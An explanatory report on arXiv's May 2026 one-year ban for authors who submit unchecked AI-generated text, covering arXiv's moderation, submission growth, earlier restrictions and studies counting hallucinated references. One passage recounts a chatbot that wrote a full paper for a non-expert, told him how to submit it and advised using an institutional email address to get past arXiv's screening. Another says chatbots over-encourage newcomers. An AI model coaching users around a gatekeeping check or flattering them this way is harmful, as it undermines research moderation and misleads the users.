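# arXiv's one-year submission ban for papers with unchecked AI-generated errors (May 2026)

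## What arXiv is and what it announced in May 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of scientific papers, the largest preprint server in the world according to Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* In May 2026 the chair of its computer science section announced a penalty for authors who submit text from an AI system without checking it. They lose the right to submit to arXiv for a year, and after that year a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. The offence that drew most attention is citing a paper that does not exist.

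### A repository without peer review

A preprint is a research paper made public before, or without, peer review. In peer review, other specialists examine a manuscript's methods and conclusions and advise the editors of a journal or conference whether to publish it. This can take months, and posting a preprint lets colleagues read and criticise the work in the meantime. Many authors also submit the same paper to a journal. arXiv also holds what Physics Today (2026) calls postprints, which are papers that a refereed journal has already accepted.

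arXiv grew out of an email list that Joanne Cohn, a string theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, started in 1989 to share unpublished manuscripts with others in the field. Paul Ginsparg, another theoretical physicist, suggested automating the list and did so in 1991. He built a web repository two years later and brought it with him to Cornell University in 2001. arXiv now holds more than three million articles. Its *Who We Are* page lists eight subject sections, which cover mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering and systems science, and the quantitative sides of biology and finance.

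arXiv has long been the main channel through which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists circulate papers before peer review, as CERN Courier (2026) noted. Machine learning researchers depend on it even more. They read, cite and build on arXiv papers long before formal publication, and some of those papers are never formally published, according to The Next Web. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argued in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in computer science and AI a complete arXiv paper can itself confer status, so the site is arguably taking over a role that competitive journals and conferences used to fill. Exclusion from arXiv is therefore more serious in these fields than losing a place to store papers.

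arXiv does check what it receives, though lightly. Before a paper appears, it goes to a moderator, a volunteer expert who holds the highest degree in the field. Moderators consider whether the paper sits in the right subject category, whether it has the form of a scholarly paper (carefully prepared sections, tables and references among other things) and whether researchers in the field would have any interest in it. They can move a paper to another category. They can also decline it, for instance because it contains plagiarised or falsified material, or because it is a course project or a research proposal with no substantive research in it.

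Nobody at arXiv works through a paper's proofs or evaluates its experiments as a journal's reviewers would, and authors receive no comments on how to improve the work. A paper that appears on arXiv has passed a specialist's screening for form and relevance, but this is very little evidence that its results are right.

Each subject section has an editorial committee with a chair. According to UKSG, a British association of librarians and publishers that described arXiv's governance after a 2023 reform, the chairs, also known as editors, are the regular members of an Editorial Advisory Council. The council acts as arXiv's editorial board and oversees moderation. Chairs seldom override a moderator's judgement of a paper's content, but they do review whether the moderator followed procedure. Before arXiv imposes the new ban, a moderator must flag the problem and the section chair must confirm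 the evidence, Ha (2026) reported for the technology site TechCrunch.

arXiv announced the ban while it was preparing to leave Cornell. On 1 July 2026 it became an independent nonprofit corporation, arXiv, Inc., partly for financial reasons. Physics Today put arXiv's expenses for the 2025 fiscal year at about $6.7 million, with a deficit of $297,000. Cornell Tech, the university's applied sciences campus in New York, had been covering such deficits but could no longer afford to. Greg Morrisett, the campus's dean, added that some donors in Europe and Asia would rather give to a standalone nonprofit than to an American university. In an announcement reprinted by Price (2026), arXiv introduced a board of eight directors and named Penelope Lewis as its first chief executive, from 17 August. Lewis trained as a chemist and had been chief publishing officer at AIP Publishing. Cornell had the final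 say on arXiv's policies until July, when the board took over that role and inherited the ban.

### Why a language model can cite a paper that does not exist

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. References are easy to imitate because they follow a regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title that sounds typical of the field, a journal and a volume number. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot without a search tool for sources, it puts together a plausible entry from patterns in its training data, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains. Every element of that entry may look right even if the paper does not exist.

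Such a citation is a hallucinated reference. An author who skims the bibliography can miss it because it "looks real to a human being", as someone interviewed for a feature in Nature (2026) put it. Tay separates hallucinated references from two other kinds of bad citation. Some entries have a slightly wrong year or title, often because of errors in the databases that researchers search. Others cite real papers that do not support the claim they are attached to. This last kind may well do more harm to a reader and is harder to detect, but it is not a hallucinated reference because the cited paper exists.

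### The five posts of 14 May

Thomas G. Dietterich is an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who works on machine learning. He chairs arXiv's computer science section, which he says posts about half of all the papers arXiv receives. On 14 May 2026, Dietterich (2026) published a series of five posts on X that began "Attention @arxiv authors". The first post drew more than 620,000 views.

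In that first post, Dietterich wrote that under arXiv's Code of Conduct, each author who signs a paper takes "full responsibility for all its contents", no matter how the contents were written. Dietterich's use of "each" later mattered a good deal to researchers with many collaborators.

In the second post he applied this to AI, saying that authors are responsible if their scientific work includes plagiarised or biased material, inappropriate language, mistakes, incorrect references or misleading statements produced by a generative tool.

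In the third post, Dietterich turned from responsibility to punishment, writing, "We have recently clarified our penalties for this." The penalties apply when there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", because then "we can't trust anything in the paper". An author who did not notice that a cited work was invented may also have missed problems that a moderator cannot inspect, such as a faulty derivation or a table of made-up results.

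The penalty, described in the fourth post, is a one-year ban, after which submissions "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue". Dietterich set no end date for this requirement.

The fifth post gave hallucinated references and meta-comments as examples of the evidence he had in mind. Meta-comments are a chatbot's remarks to its user that the author left in the paper by mistake. One of his two examples is a summary followed by "would you like me to make any changes?" The other is a note that the data in a table are only illustrative, with an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". Later accounts, including Tay's, treat this second example as a separate kind of evidence, placeholder data. That distinction makes some sense, because a table of invented figures presented as results would mislead anyone who relied on it, while a stray question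 to the user is just embarrassing.

Dietterich's second post lists faults for which authors are responsible, from biased content to simple errors, but the ban in his third post requires proof that they did not check the LLM's output. An author who used a chatbot, read the output carefully and still missed a mistake is responsible for it, but the ban he announced does not cover this. Some reporters conflated the two posts. Times Higher Education reported that arXiv would ban authors on incontrovertible evidence that a submission contained any of the listed faults, if an LLM had written them.

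Nothing in the thread forbids using AI to write a paper, and arXiv's policy on generative AI is written on the assumption that authors will use such tools. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, in keeping with the standards of their subject, and may not list the AI as an author. Within those limits, they can use a language model to draft, edit or analyse. Several early headlines obscured this. 404 Media described a ban on those who submit "obviously AI-generated work", and Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) used a similar phrase and also wrongly called Dietterich chairman of the whole repository. A paper can be obviously AI-generated and still thoroughly checked, in which case the ban as Dietterich announced it would not apply to its authors. Ha's report and The Next Web's both got this right.

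### An old duty and a newly fixed penalty

Dietterich, a section chair, described the rule in social network posts, an unusual place to find a scientific institution's rules. In May 2026, members of arXiv's section committees, including the chairs, were formally consultants to Cornell, which made the final policy decisions. So it was reasonable to ask whether he was speaking for arXiv or only for computer science, and whether the rule was new or already existed.

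The duty predates the May 2026 announcement. Dietterich attributed the sentence about full responsibility to the Code of Conduct, but it comes from arXiv's policy on authors' use of generative AI, which is now part of its moderation rules. arXiv adopted that policy on 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when the pressing question was whether a chatbot could be named as an author. arXiv decided it could not, because a computer program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to arXiv's terms. UKSG (2023) reproduced the original text, which already contained the sentence on responsibility in the same words as today. It also contained the list of faults, except for "biased content", which arXiv added later. Dietterich's second post follows the current version of the list almost word for word.

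arXiv published its older Code of Conduct in August 2019, as the librarian Price (2019) recorded at the time in *Repositories*. The code is short and general and does not mention AI. But it requires members of the arXiv community to represent their work honestly and follow arXiv's policies, so an author who breaks the policy on generative AI also breaks the code. Anyone who fails to comply with the code may receive "a warning or suspension from participation in arXiv". Dietterich's attribution was therefore loose, but it did not misstate authors' obligations or the action arXiv can take against them.

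It did help mislead the press. Dietterich cited the existing Code of Conduct and wrote that arXiv had clarified its penalties. He did not announce a change to the code, but Maruccia, writing for TechSpot, reported a "significant update" to it, and FlowingData (2026) said arXiv was updating it to account for generative AI.

Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been penalising various violations of its code, but until recently had no standard penalty for the misuse of generative AI. It was now publicising the penalty to deter people. The second half of the punishment resembles a more general power in arXiv's moderation rules, which allow it in some cases to require authors to build up a conventional publication record and to submit only work that has already appeared in conventional journals. The fixed term is new, and a first offence that might once have ended in a warning now carries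 a one-year ban.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, confirmed that this was the policy of arXiv as a whole. He told CERN Courier that the threshold was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" and explained how arXiv handles suspensions. His account differed in some ways from Dietterich's on what happens after the year ends. In an article dated 23 July, the magazine concluded that the one-strike rule was a matter of enforcement and not a new rule. That describes authors' duty accurately but understates the change for an author who gets caught, because a general power to suspend is much easier to ignore than a fixed one-year suspension.

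The one-year term was still missing from arXiv's moderation page in late November 2026, more than six months after the thread. The page had the sentence on responsibility and the list of faults, but no ban for unchecked AI output and no mention of incontrovertible evidence. The Code of Conduct has only its general clause on warnings and suspension. Tay noticed early on that the announcement had come in a thread and not on a formal page, but still advised researchers to treat it as real because Dietterich had also explained it to Nature. Sigurðsson's later interview supports that advice. Authors who check only those two pages before submitting will learn that they are responsible for every line of their paper and that arXiv can suspend them, but not for how long or on what evidence. Those details are in Dietterich's posts and the press coverage.

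## The growth in submissions and arXiv's earlier restrictions

By the time Dietterich posted his thread, arXiv's moderators had been rejecting a growing share of submissions for about three years, and authors were sending in more papers than ever. arXiv had already introduced two narrower restrictions, one on certain kinds of computer science papers and one on new authors.

### Monthly submissions since 2015

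In March 2026, arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time, according to Times Higher Education. The article compared this with 15,000 papers in 2020 and 5,000 in 2015, a sixfold rise in eleven years. The earlier figures must also be monthly, since arXiv's yearly totals are far higher.

The 2020 figure is about right. arXiv received 181,630 submissions in 2021, or 15,136 a month, about 2% more than the year before. The 2015 figure is much too low. Open Data Pages, a project that publishes free statistics, counts about 105,000 papers for 2015, or 8,750 a month. A 2016 notice in arXiv's *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020* lists October of that year as the first month with more than 10,000 submissions. Monthly submissions were therefore about three and a half times as high in March 2026 as in 2015.

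| Period | New submissions per month |
|---|---|
| 2015 (average) | about 8,750 |
| 2017 (average) | 10,293 |
| 2021 (average) | 15,136 |
| 2023 (average) | about 17,400 |
| 2024 (average) | about 20,300 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| March 2026 | more than 30,000 |

The last two rows are record months, so they make the recent rise look somewhat steeper than yearly averages would. But the running total has also grown faster in recent years. arXiv took thirty years, until the end of 2021, to receive its first two million submissions. It received nearly a million more in a little over four years, reaching 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page.

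Most of the growth is in computer science. The section received 60,989 papers in 2021, a third of arXiv's total. In 2025 it received 136,823, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*, plus 15,395 cross-lists, which are papers mainly in another subject that also appear under computer science. Computer science grew from about 5,000 papers a month in 2021 to 12,840 in September 2025, while all the other sections together grew from about 10,000 to about 13,000. The section's share of arXiv's roughly 26,000 new papers that September fits Dietterich's estimate of about half.

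Language models account for only part of the growth in submissions. Computer science submissions were already rising quickly in the early 2010s, and they rose even faster after 2015, years before ChatGPT, because of work in machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. Much of the increase since then is probably ordinary research in a field that has attracted many people and a lot of money.

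Rejections are better evidence that something else changed. Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, found that the rejection rate was low and stable for most of arXiv's history, then rose sharply from 2023. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of submissions held for review had climbed even faster than the rejection rate. arXiv holds a paper when a quality-checking tool or a moderator flags it, and rejects many of the papers it holds.

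Outsiders can't easily learn more than this because arXiv does not publish data on the papers it rejects. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, asked for such data and did not get it. By contrast, engrXiv (2025), a smaller preprint server for engineering, reported in its review of the year that it was declining roughly half of its submissions, after a wave of papers "coherent enough to pass a casual glance" that turned out to be nonsense.

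### Why weak papers take longer to reject

Ginsparg told Singh (2025), an ethnographer at the research institute Data Society, that language models have added to moderators' workload by increasing both the number of papers that arrive and the time it takes to judge each one.

For decades, he said, an experienced moderator could rely on a "one look approximation to peer review". A moderator who knew the field, its authors and its ongoing debates could tell from a quick scan whether the writer knew them too. For example, a moderator could recognize from the abstract a paper that claimed Einstein was wrong but showed no sign that its author had read any of the replies to earlier papers of that kind. Moderators could skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day this way.

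A language model removes most of those signs. The abstract of a worthless paper may now look reasonable, and so may any single paragraph. Only a reader who tries to follow the logic will find that whole steps are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the grand claims of the introduction. Good prose used to be weak evidence of effort, but Ginsparg suspects that fluent writing could now be a reason for suspicion. If, for example, a moderator needs two minutes to reject an obviously amateurish paper and twenty to find the hole in a polished one, ten polished papers take as long as a hundred amateurish ones. The number of submissions doesn't reflect this extra work.

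Ginsparg also saw how easily people outside research can now reach arXiv. His son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and in under five minutes it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. When his son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email address.

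According to Ginsparg, the surge comes mainly from new submitters, and longstanding contributors have mostly not changed their habits. Some newcomers act in good faith after a chatbot has over-encouraged them. Others pad their CVs with empty surveys or cite one another in loops to raise their citation counts. There is some evidence that people who were already publishing also add to the volume. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that authors who had adopted AI uploaded 36% more preprints to arXiv and two other servers than those who had not. The study period ended in June 2024, and energetic authors may simply adopt new tools sooner.

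Gartenberg and colleagues, the AI task force of the management journal Organization Science, had access to all 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026 and to 10,389 reviews. Their data include rejected papers, for which arXiv does not release numbers. They ran the abstracts and reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote, and used the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. In a check of 230 full manuscripts, abstracts were a fair guide to the whole text on average, but not for any particular paper.

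Submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the rise since its release may be larger. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so manuscripts with more of it account for the entire increase.

Editors rejected 70% of manuscripts with AI scores above 70% without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those scoring below 15%. They asked for revision and resubmission of 3.2% of the high-scoring group and 11.9% of the low-scoring group. Manuscripts with light AI use, scoring between 15% and 30%, did at least as well as those with almost none.

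An editor still had to open every manuscript that went no further. The journal raised the number of deputy editors, who do the first serious screening, from six to eleven, and some of them now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. It also doubled its active senior editors to about 60. Part of that expansion reduced each senior editor's load, so it overstates the extra work, but it gives some idea of how much more work volunteers can face when submissions rise 42% and most of the additional papers are poor.

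The prose itself made screening harder. Abstracts with more AI writing contained more jargon and scored worse on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length. This is consistent with Ginsparg's complaint about polish, because a text can be grammatical and sound learned while being tiring to read. A tired reader is more likely to miss that the text has no argument.

Heavy AI use may be more a sign of a weak paper than a cause of it. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the AI score was no longer significantly associated with the editors' decisions. They also found that AI-written submissions grew most at business schools that had earlier shifted their output towards a prominent list of ranked journals, which suggests that pressure to publish is part of the explanation. These findings come from one management journal, where authors wait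 months for a decision. arXiv normally posts a paper within days and charges nothing, so a careless author has even less reason not to submit.

### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

arXiv's first restriction came on 31 October 2025, the day after Singh's article appeared. It concerned two kinds of computer science paper: review articles, also called surveys, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Under the notice *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must accept such a paper after peer review before arXiv's computer science section will consider it. Authors have to supply proof, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper.

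arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. A language model can produce a summary of other people's work on demand, with no experiment to run and no theorem to prove. Moderators had previously accepted surveys and position papers at their discretion, usually when the subject was of real interest and the author well known. Having to exercise that discretion hundreds of times a month was taking them away from research papers. Other sections could adopt the same practice if they saw a similar rise.

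arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, much as Dietterich later described the ban as a clarification. Elazar and Antoniak, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University and the University of Colorado Boulder, call it a de facto change of policy. They noticed that arXiv had offered no figures in support of it and set out to supply some.

They first had a language model separate surveys and position papers from other papers by title and abstract. Its labels agreed well with their own on a test set of 140 papers. They then used two methods to estimate how much of each group LLMs had written. The Alpha method calculates the share of AI text that would best explain how often certain adjectives occur across a whole collection, so it doesn't classify individual papers. Pangram, the program that Gartenberg and colleagues also used, classifies papers one at a time.

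Elazar and Antoniak tested both methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha wrongly attributed 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the others to LLMs, perhaps because surveys have always used more of the adjectives that chatbots favour. To remove this bias they applied a standard correction from epidemiology:

corrected share = (raw share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

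With a false-positive rate of 13.1%, for example, a raw estimate of 37.6% becomes 28.2%. The formula assumes that the method misses no AI text, so the corrected figures could be too low. The results for computer science were as follows.

| Estimated share written by LLMs | Alpha, 2023 | Alpha, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and position papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
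| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Surveys and position papers do contain more LLM text than other papers, as arXiv said, but they made up only about 8% of computer science papers in 2025, some 12,000 compared with 142,000 of other kinds. Elazar and Antoniak, extrapolating from Pangram's results, estimate that LLMs wrote 4,783 review papers that year and 26,801 others, almost six times as many. They conclude that the restriction makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

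Their Pangram figures are slightly inconsistent, since 4,783 is 39% of the review papers they count, not 43%. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the percentages in the table would give a ratio of a little over six and Alpha's estimates give nearly eight. When they ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them, so many authors seem to have used a chatbot mainly for the abstract. The full-text estimates for 2025 are therefore lower, at 26% of review papers and 16% of the rest, but still imply about seven times as many non-review papers.

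It is less clear whether this makes the rule a mistake. Pangram and Alpha measure the use of AI in writing, and a paper that a careful researcher drafted with a chatbot takes a moderator no more work than any other. arXiv's complaint was about surveys without substance, and checking for journal acceptance spares moderators from judging each one. Elazar and Antoniak could also study only papers that arXiv had posted, so if moderators were already rejecting the worst surveys, surveys created more work than the posted papers suggest. Their results still show that a rule confined to surveys does not affect the great majority of AI-written papers.

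The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Review articles and position papers make up 49% of the category Computers and Society but only 2.4% of Computer Vision. Authors can still post these papers once a journal or conference accepts them, so Elazar and Antoniak overstate the effect when they write that arXiv would "censor" nearly half of Computers and Society. But the delay matters in subjects where an argument about policy may be out of date before peer review ends. The rule also passes work to reviewers who are themselves under strain. At Organization Science, more than 30% of recent peer reviews contained some AI writing, and the AI-written ones focused less on the data.

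### Endorsement for new authors

The second restriction applied to the newcomers Ginsparg was worried about. arXiv has long required new authors to be endorsed, but it used to automatically endorse those with an email address from a recognised university or research institution. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who have already posted in the relevant section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to curb a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

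An institutional email address had become a poor test of whether someone belonged to a research community. Alumni keep university accounts, and hospitals and departmental mailing lists share the same domains. The chatbot on Ginsparg's hike had recommended using such an address. Singh had proposed in October that a colleague or co-author should vouch for every new submitter, and the January rule is similar.

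According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author in mathematics may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted earlier. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor should therefore notice little difference. An independent researcher with no contacts in the field has a harder time getting endorsed, whether or not they have used a chatbot.

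### What the two restrictions left uncovered

Under these rules, a computer scientist who had posted on arXiv before could still submit a research paper with ten invented references. The October rule did not apply because the paper was not a survey, and the author needed no endorsement. A physicist or mathematician with an earlier paper in the same section could do the same, and could also submit surveys. If a moderator noticed the references and rejected the paper, the author lost very little and could submit another. Because there was no standard penalty, few authors would have thought about suspension when deciding whether to check their references.

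The ban applies to every section, every kind of paper, and established authors as well as beginners. It gives careless authors something to lose. It also helps moderators, because an invented reference is much easier to prove than a bad argument. Anyone can look for the cited paper without having to understand the paper that cites it.

But the ban does little about the papers that take longest to judge. The Next Web pointed out that it will catch researchers who did not read what they submitted but miss those who use a language model to write something fluent and scientifically empty. If such a paper has no errors in its bibliography and no leftover chatbot remarks, arXiv has no grounds for a ban, and a moderator still has to follow the argument to find out what is wrong with it.

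## How common hallucinated references are

In August 2025, about one in every 250 references in new arXiv papers cited a work that does not exist, according to the largest study of the problem so far. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and estimated that four large collections of research gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The study, whose six authors include Ginsparg, dates from May 2026, the month of arXiv's announcement. An audit of biomedical papers, published in The Lancet the same month, found only 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of articles. The two results do not really conflict, because the teams were able to check very different things.

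### How Zhao and colleagues counted

The study covers 1,465,145 arXiv preprints from January 2020 to August 2025, along with preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, and SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences, law and the humanities. To compare unreviewed work with peer-reviewed articles, Zhao and colleagues also took a random tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical journal articles, and removed any preprints.

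No database lists every academic work, so a search can miss a real paper, such as one in a small journal in another language. Software can also misread a cited title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how the share of references they could not find changed after the release of ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to language models. They did not try to decide whether each missing reference was hallucinated.

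*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the matching rules. The researchers first dropped references without a title, 18.2% of the total. They looked up the remaining titles in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research. A title counted as found if it was within three single-character edits of a catalogued title, if one of the two began or ended with the other, or if the two differed by no more than a tenth of their combined length. This found 95.1% of the references.

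GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed unmatched items that were not academic works, such as news articles and software documentation, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. It also re-extracted titles that the software had garbled, and a repeat search lowered the share to 1.54%.

The last step was a search of Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if the title appeared in at least three citing papers or other records. The threshold was three because Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, and some of those works don't exist. Such entries have multiplied since 2024, so an author who looks up a hallucinated reference may now find an entry for it.

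Some references had always failed this search. Before ChatGPT the unmatched share was fairly stable in all four collections, and Zhao and colleagues took it as the error rate of their own method. They then fitted a regression that amounts to this:

unmatched share in month *t* = unmatched share in November 2022 + ε(*t*)

Here ε(*t*) is the rise since the month of ChatGPT's release. The regression also allows for the journals and conferences that authors cite, since a shift towards obscure venues would raise the unmatched share without any help from AI. To turn the rate into a number, they multiplied it by *R*(*t*), the number of references in that month:

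hallucinated references in month *t* = *R*(*t*) × ε(*t*)

These are their results for the last month of data.

| Collection | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

To estimate the remaining months, the researchers fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly numbers and projected it to December. The total of 146,932 is therefore partly a forecast and would be better rounded to "roughly 150,000".

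Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central and about a quarter from arXiv. Most of the nearly 150,000 references are in journal articles, although Times Higher Education reported that all of them were on preprint servers. If arXiv's share was the same all year as in August, it would account for about 39,000 of them.

SSRN's count of 767 hallucinated references looks too small for its 1.91% rate. Together, the two figures imply only about 40,000 references in the month, a tenth of SSRN's monthly average in the study. Either the August data were incomplete or most of that month's references had no usable title. SSRN contributes so little to the total that this hardly affects the arXiv estimate.

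Zhao and colleagues rightly call their total conservative. They tested only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as a real reference. Their matching rules also allowed small differences, and an invented title that already appeared in three other papers would count as real.

An error in the other direction is also possible. New papers cite recent work, which the catalogues may not have added yet, and this would raise the unmatched share at the end of the period. A check by hand makes a large error of this kind unlikely. Eight students took 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, and searched for them without AI tools. The method predicts what proportion of these should be hallucinated:

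hallucinated share of unmatched references = ε / (ε + share unmatched before ChatGPT)

If, for example, 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and that share has since risen by 0.39 percentage points, about 57% of the unmatched references should be invented. The students' results agreed with the predictions in all four collections, within the margin of error. With 100 references per collection, that margin is about ten percentage points either way, so the check supports the rough size of the estimate but can't confirm its decimal places.

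The link between hallucinated references and AI is statistical. Across arXiv's subfields, hallucination rates were higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. A second method of estimating AI use gave a correlation of 0.36. Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither this study nor the one in The Lancet proves that a language model produced any particular reference.

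### A few bad references in many papers

Zhao and colleagues did not find that a small number of people mass-producing junk account for most hallucinated references. The share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the bibliography, rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. At arXiv's volume in September 2025, 3.6 points would be more than 900 papers a month. SSRN had more heavily affected papers, with a rise of 2 points, but lightly affected papers increased much more there too.

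Most of the papers that could lead to a ban therefore look like ordinary research with one or two bad references. Zhao and colleagues think authors ask a chatbot for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and paste some in without checking them all.

Computer science and the social sciences had much higher rates than other fields. The rise was steepest from the middle of 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, although researchers were already using it to polish their prose by early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of newer tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. If they are right, web access has not solved the problem, perhaps because it also leads people to take more of their references from these tools.

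Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Rates were markedly lower in journals in the top tenth by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no consistent relationship with impact in between. This is a weakness in arXiv's peer-review requirement, because a journal's acceptance is weak evidence that anyone checked the bibliography.

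### Junior authors and famous names

Papers with hallucinated references tend to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers from the same month and field, and were much more likely to have published none. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the bibliography before submission.

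By 2025 these authors had closed the gap in output, with their productivity on arXiv nearly doubling relative to the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues think this suggests that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of inaccurate work. That may be true, but early-career researchers would be catching up with established colleagues anyway, and this kind of comparison cannot easily separate the two effects. The finding about experience is firmer, and it fits Ginsparg's impression that the surge in submissions comes mainly from newcomers.

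A hallucinated reference often has invented authors as well as an invented title. When the names belong to real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent. They had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be classified as men, based on first names alone.

Real references in the same papers also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors. This suggests that chatbots steer credit to already well-known authors even when every reference they supply is real. Checking whether the cited works exist can't detect this bias, and a ban for hallucinated references doesn't address it.

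### Why The Lancet's count is so much lower

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, and four colleagues published their audit as a letter to The Lancet on 7 May 2026, a week before Dietterich's thread. They collected 2,471,758 PubMed Central papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical research.

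For each reference, their software compared the record behind the identifier with the work the paper claimed to cite. If the two did not match, it applied several filters to remove false alarms and then searched for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. It counted a reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reported that 91% of the references the software labelled fabricated really were.

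Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The "12-fold" rise reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and other coverage refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

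As on arXiv, most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. One exception was a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Each was tailored to the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues considered this consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers or places on their author lists. They could not establish what caused the overall rise, but named AI, deliberate misconduct and changes to the set of journals in PubMed Central as possible factors.

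At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of these papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues reported in the Lancet for a 37-month period. The different dates explain little of this gap. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues were finding about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references they checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is 0.27%, about twenty times higher.

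The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will often have no identifier, and they could catch it only if it carried the identifier of a real paper. Most hallucinated references would be expected among the 28.5 million they did not check. Their filters must also have removed some fabricated references, and they measured precision but not recall, the proportion of all fabricated references that the system finds. They counted 4,046 individual cases that met strict criteria, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total without being able to say which references were hallucinated.

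A third estimate is closer to the higher figure. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by Nature's news team and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The company screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers. Nature's reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 are 1.6% of the sample. If that share held for the roughly seven million publications that appeared that year, more than 110,000 would have the same problem. The true share may be higher, because the reporters did not check the few hundred other papers that the software flagged as carrying some risk.

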